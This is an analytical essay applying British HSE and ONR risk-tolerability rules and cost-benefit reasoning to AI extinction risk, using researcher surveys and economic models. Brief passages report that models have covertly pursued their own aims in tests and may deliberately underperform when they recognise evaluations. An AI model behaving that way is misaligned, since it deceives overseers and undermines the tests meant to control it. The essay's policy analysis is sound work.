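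These are serious objections to a theory meant to cover every imaginable case. They matter less for a safety regulator, which compares changes in risk on one planet and never has to choose between saving everyone alive and saving ten times as many people. But people who care about future generations will want a limit above the present population, and a higher limit lets campaigners like this one justify more expensive demands.

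### When precaution forbids everything

Fanaticism at least tells the regulator what to do. Paralysis is the opposite problem, in which a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead to paralysis. They require regulators to act against a possible serious harm even without proof that it will happen, but acting can cause serious harm too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. Testing a new medicine for longer protects some patients from side effects while leaving others untreated. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both the nuclear plant and the ban. Sunstein thinks it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

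The philosopher Neil Manson goes further in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), arguing that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require action, anyone can oppose the action by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. For example, it is unlikely but possible that a treaty to cut greenhouse gases would ruin economies, bring dangerous governments to power and lead to nuclear war.

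The developer can answer the campaigner in the same way. The replacement training method might have its own route to extinction, or the £50 billion might have paid for research that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. Suppose the current method has a three in a trillion chance of causing extinction and the replacement has a two in a trillion chance. With an infinite loss, the comparison is

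(3 × 10⁻¹² × ∞) − (2 × 10⁻¹² × ∞) = ∞ − ∞

which has no defined value. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either method.

The British formula partly avoids the problem, because Δp is the overall change in probability. A regulator who subtracts the probabilities before multiplying finds that the replacement cuts the risk by one in a trillion. But the developer must then replace the method at any price. If somebody revises the second estimate from two in a trillion to four, a difference nobody could detect, the replacement makes extinction more likely and the duty changes from unlimited spending to none. With the finite present-generation loss and a factor of ten, the same revision changes the duty by only £139,000.

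Subtracting first also works only when both losses are the same. If one method risks extinction and the other risks permanent disempowerment, a regulator who treats both losses as infinite cannot subtract one risk from the other. Wilkinson describes a more general paralysis in *The unexpected value of the future*. He argues that ranking options by expected value may leave people unable to compare any option with any other, even an identical one. He thinks this seems absurd and looks for ways to avoid it.

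### Requiring a plausible threat

Defenders of precaution reply that it should apply only to threats that pass some test of plausibility. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose another option. They should also consider only realistic outcomes, which excludes Manson's chain of disasters.

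Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires a scientifically plausible mechanism for the harm. He also requires consistency, meaning that the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. These requirements answer the campaigner well. If an unsupported story is enough to justify replacing the training method, another unsupported story is enough to forbid the replacement. If the regulator asks for evidence, both stories fail and the developer can carry on.

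A plausibility test deals with paralysis better than with fanaticism, because a threat can be well understood and still very unlikely. Nobody doubts how an asteroid could kill people, but scientists have put the yearly chance of an extinction-level strike at roughly 1 in 100 million. If extinction is an infinite loss, even that small a chance justifies spending everything to prevent it. The test also doesn't rule out Sunstein's more realistic examples, since coal smoke and untreated illness are real dangers.

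Whether AI counts as a realistic threat depends on how many of the steps to catastrophe need evidence. Researchers have observed models covertly pursuing their own aims in tests, behaviour that a takeover would involve. The steps from there to everyone's death or permanent defeat are much less certain. But Gardiner's principle is meant for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, so uncertainty about those steps does not by itself make the threat unrealistic. AI is therefore a much better candidate for precaution than the campaigner's training method, whose only support is that nobody can disprove it.

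### Do these objections apply to AI?

Many AI researchers put the total risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 1% or more. A 1% risk is 100 times Buffon's threshold and 10 billion times the campaigner's one in a trillion. But the British test uses only the reduction in risk, Δp, and a single safeguard may reduce a large risk by very little. Some of the objections depend on the total risk and others on the reduction.

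*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine concern for the long-term future. In the interview, Kosonen says that existential risks, taken together, are too likely to ignore. She takes more seriously the argument that any one person's chance of making a difference is small enough to ignore. On that view, a developer could admit that the risk is 1% and still refuse a safeguard because it would almost certainly change nothing.

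She replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Many operators could each fire a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it, and if enough of them fire, they will probably succeed. If every operator ignores its own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Safeguards on AI could fail in the same way. Suppose 10,000 separate measures would each cut the risk by one in a million. Together they would remove a 1% risk, yet under Buffon's threshold every developer could refuse all of them. A rule that considered the measures together would avoid this, but it would no longer excuse anyone from contributing.

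Ordinary safety measures also depend on small differences in probability. The shut-off system at the fuel depot has about a 1 in 900,000 chance of preventing an explosion on any given day. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that dismisses the usual long-term projects without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

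Russell makes a similar point with a woman who misses her mother's birthday party because she has a cough. It is probably an allergy, but it could be Covid, and her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice will very probably achieve nothing, but she may still be right to make it. Most safety spending is like this, so an AI safeguard is not fanatical just because it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

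The table shows which number each objection depends on, and how it applies if the total risk from AI is 1%.

| Objection or rule | What it depends on | Effect on AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mugging | The reduction | Applies when the reduction is minute |
| Ignoring unlikely catastrophes | The total risk | Does not apply, because 1% is too large |
| Ignoring unlikely differences | The reduction | Could excuse single safeguards, but not a large group of them |
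| Manson's imagined catastrophes | The evidence for the threat | Weak against AI risk as a whole, strong against unsupported routes |
| Infinite losses on both sides | Whether the overall reduction is above zero | Applies when a safeguard might also increase the risk |

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a large total risk can even count against a safeguard if later centuries will be just as dangerous. A developer could therefore accept that AI is very dangerous and still deny that preventing extinction this century has astronomical value. It could not use the same argument to dismiss the loss to the present generation, which doesn't depend on later centuries.

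If a safeguard removes a tenth of a 1% risk, counting only the present generation's loss and applying a factor of ten already justifies spending more than the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay more than that, so treating the loss as infinite makes no practical difference. For the £50 billion replacement, an infinite loss changes whether the spending is justified only if the reduction in risk is smaller than about 1 in 2.8 million. Nobody could measure a reduction that small, and as it shrinks towards one in a trillion, it also becomes harder to know whether the replacement reduces the risk at all.

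## Is AI extinction risk already in the region where cost is no defence?

British regulators can forbid an activity without putting a value on the lives it endangers. In the top band of the tolerability of risk framework, if the remaining risk is above a fixed limit, the operator must reduce it or stop, however much that costs. ONR tells its inspectors that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk.

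This route to prohibition doesn't require treating extinction as an infinite loss. The gross disproportion test depends on Δp, how much a safeguard cuts the risk, whereas a limit applies to the total risk that remains. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Halving the risk is not enough, however much that costs, because 1 in 4,000 is still above the limit. Once the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer can again refuse a further safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate. If extinction were an infinite loss, the developer would have to keep spending as long as any risk remained.

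### Where the limits are

The limits for individuals come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE based the limit for workers on the risks that people in dangerous jobs already accepted. It chose a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, which was about the most that any large group of British workers faced. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For members of the public, HSE set a limit ten times lower, 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant, which was about the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident.

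HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) kept both figures and applied the framework to other industries. It also set a limit for large accidents, under which the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

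For nuclear sites, ONR bases its target on accidents that could eventually kill 100 or more people. The 2014 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles sets the upper limit for such accidents at 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Risk | Intolerable above | Same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 9.5% |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2% |
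| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.1% |

If an accident would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of extinction. The limit on risk to one member of the public is therefore also a limit on extinction risk, and a regulator can apply it without deciding how much worse it is to lose everybody.

New technology may have to meet a stricter standard. After a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted 1 in 100,000 a year as the benchmark for the risk that a new nuclear station could impose on any member of the public. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. It chose the lower figure for new stations because they could broadly achieve it, a reason that may not apply to AI.

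### What happens above a limit

HSE rules out an activity in the top band "as a matter of principle", unless the operator can change it so that the risk falls into a lower band or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. For example, firefighters and other emergency workers can face intolerable risks for a short time while saving lives. A ban also doesn't fully deal with a hazard that is already widespread, such as asbestos in old buildings, which somebody still has to remove.

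ONR is more lenient towards existing plants than new ones. It generally expects a new facility to meet the limits. Under the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an existing plant above a limit may keep running only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk further in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as is reasonably practicable. Cost is therefore a factor in whether an existing plant may keep running.

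An AI developer would probably rely on ONR's exception for cases where stopping is no safer, and argue that if it held back, a less careful company would build the same system. That exception is meant for places such as an old nuclear store, where the dangerous material is already inside and doing nothing may be worse than opening the building to clear it. An AI system that nobody has built creates no danger of its own. A rival's system might, but ONR considers only what is within a duty-holder's control when it judges whether a risk is ALARP. It can take account of risks at other companies afterwards, when it decides what action to take. So the regulator could weigh the argument about rivals at that stage, but the developer could not use it to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

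The limits also have less legal force than their name suggests. The law requires risks to be reduced so far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR says that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. The dose limits in the radiation regulations are binding, but ONR's other targets are guidance for inspectors. According to the draft principles, the whole risk framework has "no legal status" and doesn't by itself give inspectors a basis for recommending a particular action.

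An operator can therefore exceed a limit without committing an offence. The nuclear site licence makes the limits effective, because under it ONR can refuse permission for an activity or shut a plant down. A regulator that wanted to apply the same limits to AI would need similar powers. Otherwise a developer could reply that it had done everything reasonably practicable, which is all the 1974 Act requires.

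The nuclear limits may soon change, because ONR (2026) intends to update its risk framework after the government's expert panel on tolerability reports. The numerical changes listed in the draft are all at the lower end of the scale. For example, the yearly dose to a member of the public below which inspectors stop scrutinising a risk would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. More small risks could then escape scrutiny, but the change would not make any large risk tolerable.

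### What researchers have estimated

The best-known estimates of extinction risk from AI come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in California. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the number who took part in each survey, though only some answered each question.

| Survey | Took part | Outcome in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
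| 2016 | 352 | Machines better than humans at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | AI advances cause it | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
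| 2023 | 2,778 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. About 15% of the researchers the survey team contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less likely than others to reply.

The answers are not entirely consistent. The median probability for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice that for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of control probably brought a particular danger to mind. A twofold difference matters when the answer is compared with a limit that it exceeds by a factor of five.

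These figures show what researchers thought in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The two surveys from 2026 do not replace them, because one was of a public audience at Harvard and the other was about a different outcome.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median specialist in AI risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

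### Comparing the estimates with the limits

To compare these estimates with a yearly limit, suppose that the danger is the same every year. If P is the chance of extinction over T years, the yearly chance is

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

For a 5% chance over 100 years, h is about 0.00051, or 1 in 1,950 a year. That is five times the limit for the public. The average person would be more likely to die from AI each year than British farm and forestry workers were to die at work in 1999–2000, when their annual risk was about 1 in 13,000.

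| Estimate | Yearly chance | Compared with the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | Half |
| 1% over a century | 1 in 9,950 | Equal |
| Risk specialists: 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,560 | 4 times |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% over a century | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times |
| 10% over a century | 1 in 950 | 11 times |
| 5%, all of it within 20 years | 1 in 390 | 26 times |

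The last row matters because few people expect the danger to be the same every year. If most of the risk falls in the decades when AI first overtakes humans, the yearly risk in those decades is much higher than the average over a century. The starting point of Jones's model, a 1% risk over the next ten years, is about 0.1% a year, which is ten times the limit.

The limits for large accidents give similar results. Read literally, HSE's criterion for accidents that kill more than 50 people covers extinction, and a risk of 1 in 1,950 a year is about two and a half times the limit. It is also about 50 times the nuclear limit for accidents that kill 100 or more. These comparisons give extinction no extra weight, since a chemical works explosion that killed more than 50 people would be intolerable at the same probability.

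The comparison could overstate the risk because the survey combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, while the limits concern deaths. If nobody dies from disempowerment, and extinction makes up less than about a fifth of the 5%, each person's chance of dying is within the public limit.

The survey also covers every AI system anyone might build, whereas HSE set its limit for a single plant. If six companies contributed equally to the 5%, each one's risk would be slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year, and each could say that its own risk was tolerable. HSE faced the same problem with nuclear power. It accepted that the risk from "the whole family of plants" mattered, and in 1988 it suggested a limit for an entire programme of reactors. In the 1992 revision it went back to a limit for each plant, partly because the government would approve stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky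 future designs would be. It still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors that people would tolerate.

An AI developer could easily evade a risk limit on each company by splitting into ten, which would make each part's risk look tolerable without making anybody safer. A regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and then divide it among developers, and HSE never worked out how to do that for reactors.

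### Extending the line to eight billion deaths

A limit that treats 50 deaths and eight billion deaths alike seems too lenient towards extinction. Safety engineers usually deal with this by plotting the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many. They then draw a line across the graph, and any plant whose curve goes above the line fails. HSE supplied one point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend it to other sizes of accident, somebody has to choose how steeply the line falls:

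F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a

If a is one, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. The limit for 8.2 billion deaths is then 1 in 820 billion a year. The researchers' 5% over a century is equivalent to an annual risk 420 million times higher than that.

The result is hard to take seriously as a limit. It would make a technology intolerable even if the technology exposed each person to only two millionths of the yearly risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, roughly 1 in 100 million a year, is about 8,000 times higher than the line. HSE used these graphs partly to compare industrial accidents with natural disasters that people already live with, and by that comparison the line is far too low.

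The limit also depends heavily on choices that nobody has good grounds for making. If a is two, as in criteria that give extra weight to large accidents, the limit becomes 1 in 130 quintillion. A regulator could instead scale the limit to the number of people exposed. HSE's point allows a site about 0.01 deaths a year on average. If 10,000 people live near the site, that is one death a year for every million people. Applied to the whole world, that rate would permit a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year. The two methods start from the same figure but give limits that differ by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

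Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander raised a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). They argued that such lines can lead to unreasonable decisions even for ordinary accidents, because whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line.

Two invented plants, judged against a line on which a is 1, show the problem. The first can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, so the plant fails. The second can have accidents of every size up to 10,000 deaths, but its curve stays just below the line throughout, so it passes. Yet the first plant kills an average of 0.011 people a year, while the second kills almost 0.1, about nine times as many.

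The lines can also produce contradictory decisions. Suppose one design is slightly over the limit for accidents with ten deaths and another is slightly over it for accidents with 1,000, so both fail. If the company tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of each kind of accident is halved, and the combined curve is below the line everywhere. The company would then be allowed to toss the coin but not to build whichever design it selected.

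Evans and Verlander preferred to add up the harm from all possible accidents, giving each size of accident whatever weight seems right, and to judge the total. For extinction, this requires deciding how much the loss is worth, which the limits were supposed to avoid. The individual limit is a better guide because it doesn't depend on extending a line from a chemical works to the whole of humanity, though it doesn't account for what makes extinction especially bad.

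### Bans without a number

HSE can also judge a risk intolerable without calculating it. It describes two situations in which no available option would make a risk tolerable:

- The risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work in practice.
- Society's concerns about the risk cannot be allayed, even if experts think the controls are adequate.

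Bans on the first ground are rare. In 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily and so is very hard to contain. When HSE reconsidered the ban, it kept it partly because industry had alternatives, which made the effort of controlling the chemical disproportionate. So even here, cost and the lack of any great need for the chemical played some part. HSE's example of a ban on the second ground is the one on employing people under 18 in jobs such as lead smelting.

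HSE also believes that society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". If any consequence fits that description, extinction does. But HSE gives no example of a ban on this ground alone, and a regulator who applied it to every conceivable route to extinction would have to act on even the campaigner's one in a trillion chance. The principle is more useful as a reason to examine a plausible threat closely than as a rule for deciding which threats to forbid.

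### Who argues that AI has crossed the line?

The starkest view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. If they are right, the risk is above the limit beyond which cost is no defence, wherever exactly that limit lies.

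Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a case closer to British safety practice in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which MIRI published as the three writers' own opinion. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. No policy gave the level of risk the company considered acceptable once all its safeguards were in place, or a way to estimate the total risk. They say that NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

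They suspect that an honest estimate would show an unacceptable risk "whether or not upsides are taken into account", which would put AI in the intolerable region. They recommend a milder rule, under which a developer should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. A large enough benefit could then justify a 5% chance of extinction, which a fixed limit would not allow.

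They also explain why the companies' own tests may not settle the matter. A test shows only the minimum that a model can do, and capable models may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which a reactor can't do during an inspection. If they are right, AI fits HSE's first ground for a ban better than most industrial hazards do, because nobody could be confident that the controls were working.

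In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The suggested red lines would forbid, among other things, giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval. Like the ban on 2-naphthylamine, they forbid particular things without requiring anyone to calculate the risk.

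In October, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. These conditions for lifting a ban are close to the opposites of HSE's two grounds for imposing one. The first would fail if nobody could be confident in the controls, and the second if the public still objected after experts were satisfied.

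Companies have accepted part of this in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes thresholds in eight areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception and models that act autonomously. It advises developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data is limited and the technology is changing quickly.

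Such thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, which developers can test more easily than the chance of extinction. But someone still has to decide how dangerous a capability must be to count as intolerable. A company that sets its own threshold can place it just above what its next model can do. HSE's fixed limits for the public are designed to prevent this.

### Can opinions put a risk above the limit?

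The most obvious objection is that 5% is an opinion. Nobody has observed an extinction from AI, whereas the designers of a nuclear plant can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. ONR's draft says that its framework rests on "actual industrial information", and that comparing a risk directly with the limits requires a realistic or best estimate of that risk. Researchers who build AI are experts in the technology but have no record of predicting catastrophes.

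Nuclear estimates also involve a good deal of judgement. In 1992 HSE could not calculate how often operators might badly misunderstand the state of a reactor, so it judged that human error and similar factors would raise the likelihood of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. It was stricter about software. Because nobody could test every combination of inputs, HSE would not accept a claim that a safety program failed less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it required a simpler backup system.

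HSE's general approach to uncertainty supports the same conclusion. When the likelihood of a harm is very uncertain, HSE assumes the harm will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This assumption helps to decide what precautions a hazard needs, but it can hardly show that a risk exceeds a limit, because it would make every poorly understood hazard intolerable.

The disagreement between forecasters weakens the case for prohibition more than the lack of data does, because the specialists' estimate of 3% is above the public limit and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. The superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a few years, but those records may be weak evidence of their accuracy on an unprecedented event several decades away. A regulator can let development continue under the ordinary test if it trusts the superforecasters, but not if it trusts the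 specialists.

The estimates therefore don't prove that AI is in the intolerable region, but they are strong enough that a developer can't assume it is outside. Under British practice, the duty-holder must produce the evidence. To show that its systems were within the public limit, a developer would need good reasons to believe that the chance of extinction was below about 1% a century. If the limit applied to the whole industry, each developer's share would be lower still.

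### Do limits for factories apply to AI?

HSE said its criterion for 50 deaths applied directly only to major industrial installations, and might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI differs from such installations much more than a dam does. HSE also described its limits as guidelines to be used with common sense.

This objection is strong against extending the line to eight billion deaths, but weaker against the limit for individuals. HSE derived that limit from the risks people already lived with, and proposed it for large plants "in any industry". It is hard to see why people should have to face a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of death from a data centre if they should not face it from a refinery. If anything, HSE's reason for thinking its limits lenient counts against the objection, because it had set them for the activities hardest to control, and most industries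 did much better.

HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 already allows for an activity's benefits, because HSE set it for risks imposed on people "in the wider interest of society". A developer could argue that AI justifies a higher risk because it offers much more than a refinery does. Tolerability does depend on the benefits people get in return, and HSE accepts that what they tolerate may differ between peace and war. But the developer would be asking for a new limit, and would have to argue that AI's benefits are far greater than the ones HSE had in mind.

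HSE thought that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should settle such a question. In 1992 it left them to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks, because the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable. Parliament represents nearly everyone at risk from a British power station, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people at risk from an AI system that could kill everyone.

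## Can the benefits that AI safeguards delay or forgo count against them?

If a developer holds back an AI system to make it safer, it may lose profit, and patients may wait longer for treatments the system would have helped discover. Under the British test, the developer can count its own lost profit against the safeguard, but it probably cannot count the patients' longer wait.

### Whose losses count

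ONR lets a duty-holder count any cost it bears in adopting a safeguard, but not risks or sacrifices outside its own undertaking, or business. If a safeguard at one nuclear site creates a risk that a neighbouring site must pay to control, the first operator cannot use that cost to argue against the safeguard unless the same company runs both sites.

Outsiders' losses can therefore count for a safeguard but not against it. If an accident would kill people outside the site or ruin their businesses, the safeguard is worth more, but if the safeguard leaves them short of electricity for a month, that hardship is not counted against it.

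For AI, the difference could be enormous. Suppose a safeguard delays a system by six weeks. The developer loses £5 billion in profit, and 700,000 people die because cures arrive later. At HSE's value for each death, those lives are worth about £1.6 trillion, more than 300 times the lost profit, but the developer could count only the lost profit against the safeguard.

It might reply that ONR does include outside dangers that a duty-holder can do something about. But that provision seems meant for hazards such as a flood that could damage a reactor. A developer may be able to help cure malaria, but malaria doesn't affect the safety of its system.

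Harm that the safeguard itself causes is different from benefits that it delays or forgoes. ONR expects duty-holders to consider whether a safety measure brings new risks, for instance by activating when it shouldn't. If a filter stopped a medical chatbot from telling a patient to call an ambulance, the fault would lie in the developer's own product, and the developer should subtract any resulting deaths from the filter's benefit.

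ONR says it has neither the authority nor the capability to judge national interests such as decarbonisation, "keeping the lights on" and defence of the realm. It can consider the wider public interest when it decides how to act on a breach or an application, but that decision is separate from whether the duty-holder has met the legal test.

The benefits of nuclear power are weighed at an earlier stage, called regulatory justification. Before anyone may use ionising radiation for some purpose, an assessment must show that the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health. Inspectors can then insist on safeguards without asking again whether the country needs reactors. If AI had no such stage, its benefits to the public would never be formally weighed, and developers would have good reason to complain.

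### Letting the regulator consider growth

In its March 2026 plan, the UK government promised to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. The plan repeatedly says that delay has a cost. In his foreword, the Prime Minister proposes that a decision should not proceed if it adds cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit".

How far this goes depends on the drafting. The government says in one passage that ONR will be able to consider these factors, but in another it promises ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals. A regulator that is allowed to consider growth can still put safety first whenever the two conflict, but one with a duty to promote growth would find that harder to justify.

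The plan also does not say that growth will become part of the sacrifice in the gross disproportion test. If ONR considers growth only when deciding what action to take, an operator that refuses a reasonably practicable safeguard still breaks the law, though ONR may be more willing to let it carry on.

An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator weigh delayed cures, slower growth and the danger of a hostile state building the most powerful systems first. To be consistent, the regulator would also have to weigh harms to the wider public unrelated to extinction, such as lost jobs.

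Lost growth alone would seldom excuse a developer from a safeguard against extinction. Suppose AI would raise world output by 1%, or about £900 billion a year. A six-week delay would then lose about £104 billion. At a disproportion factor of ten, and counting only people now alive, the developer would have to accept that delay if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1.8 million. The lives AI could have saved during the delay are a much stronger argument against it.

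### Delay on the scale of civilisation

At the rate of loss that Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a six-week delay in settling space costs more than 10²⁰ potential lives.

He still put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Extinction would remove the whole future, whereas a delay would remove only a tiny part at its start. If the future lasts a billion years, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 9 billion.

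Anyone who gives full weight to future generations has little reason to worry about the benefits that a short delay postpones. Safety and speed conflict mostly for people who count only those now alive, a view Bostrom considers in his more recent work.

### What people now alive stand to gain

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a heart patient having a dangerous operation, which he prefers to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill them. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes a great deal.

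His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

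which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure concerns only whether average lifespan increases, and few people would choose on that basis. Bostrom himself observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. The model also deliberately leaves out future generations, and it compares an immediate launch only with never launching.

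His later models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In these models, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. An earlier launch is better when safety work progresses very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

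Those short delays depend partly on how he models death. He assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, which means 2.5% of people die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The rate is lower because most people are too young to be near death. For delays of a few years, the model therefore overstates the loss of life about threefold. In its simplest version, when the risk is already low, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. With the real death rate, a cut of about 0.7 points would be enough.

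The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His plan assumes that a developer can keep the system secure and under control while studying it, and that whoever is in charge will act on the test results.

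People would not gain equally from an early AI launch. Those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want one than those who are young and comfortable. A single safety rule therefore favours some people over others, whether it is strict or lenient.

### How much risk would people accept for growth?

Economists have asked a similar question about income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They should continue for as long as

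v(c) < g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about six. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should stop when v reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. People then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of two, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, so they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they never use the AI under either assumption.

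In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI, which can also reduce ordinary deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) does a similar calculation for an AI that takes over economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that people would accept in each case.

| What AI offers | Logarithmic utility (approximate for Jones) | Risk aversion of two |
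|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Jones: unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half as many deaths each year | 57% | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth, 3% discount rate | 45% | About 1 in 87,000 |

Longer life makes the greatest difference in the right-hand column. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from any amount of extra consumption, but a lower death rate is directly comparable with a chance of extinction. Halving ordinary mortality is therefore worth far more to that person than becoming infinitely rich.

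Growiec and Prettner regard a risk aversion of two as realistic and conclude that people should refuse the technology unless it is almost completely safe. That conclusion depends heavily on where they set the zero point of satisfaction. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results fit a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value, their formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8%. The figure of 1 in 87,000 is therefore weak evidence that people would refuse AI at almost any risk.

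The choice they pose is also starker than it needs to be. In their model, growth accelerates only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people could stay in charge while AI helped cure diseases, they could have much of the benefit without that danger.

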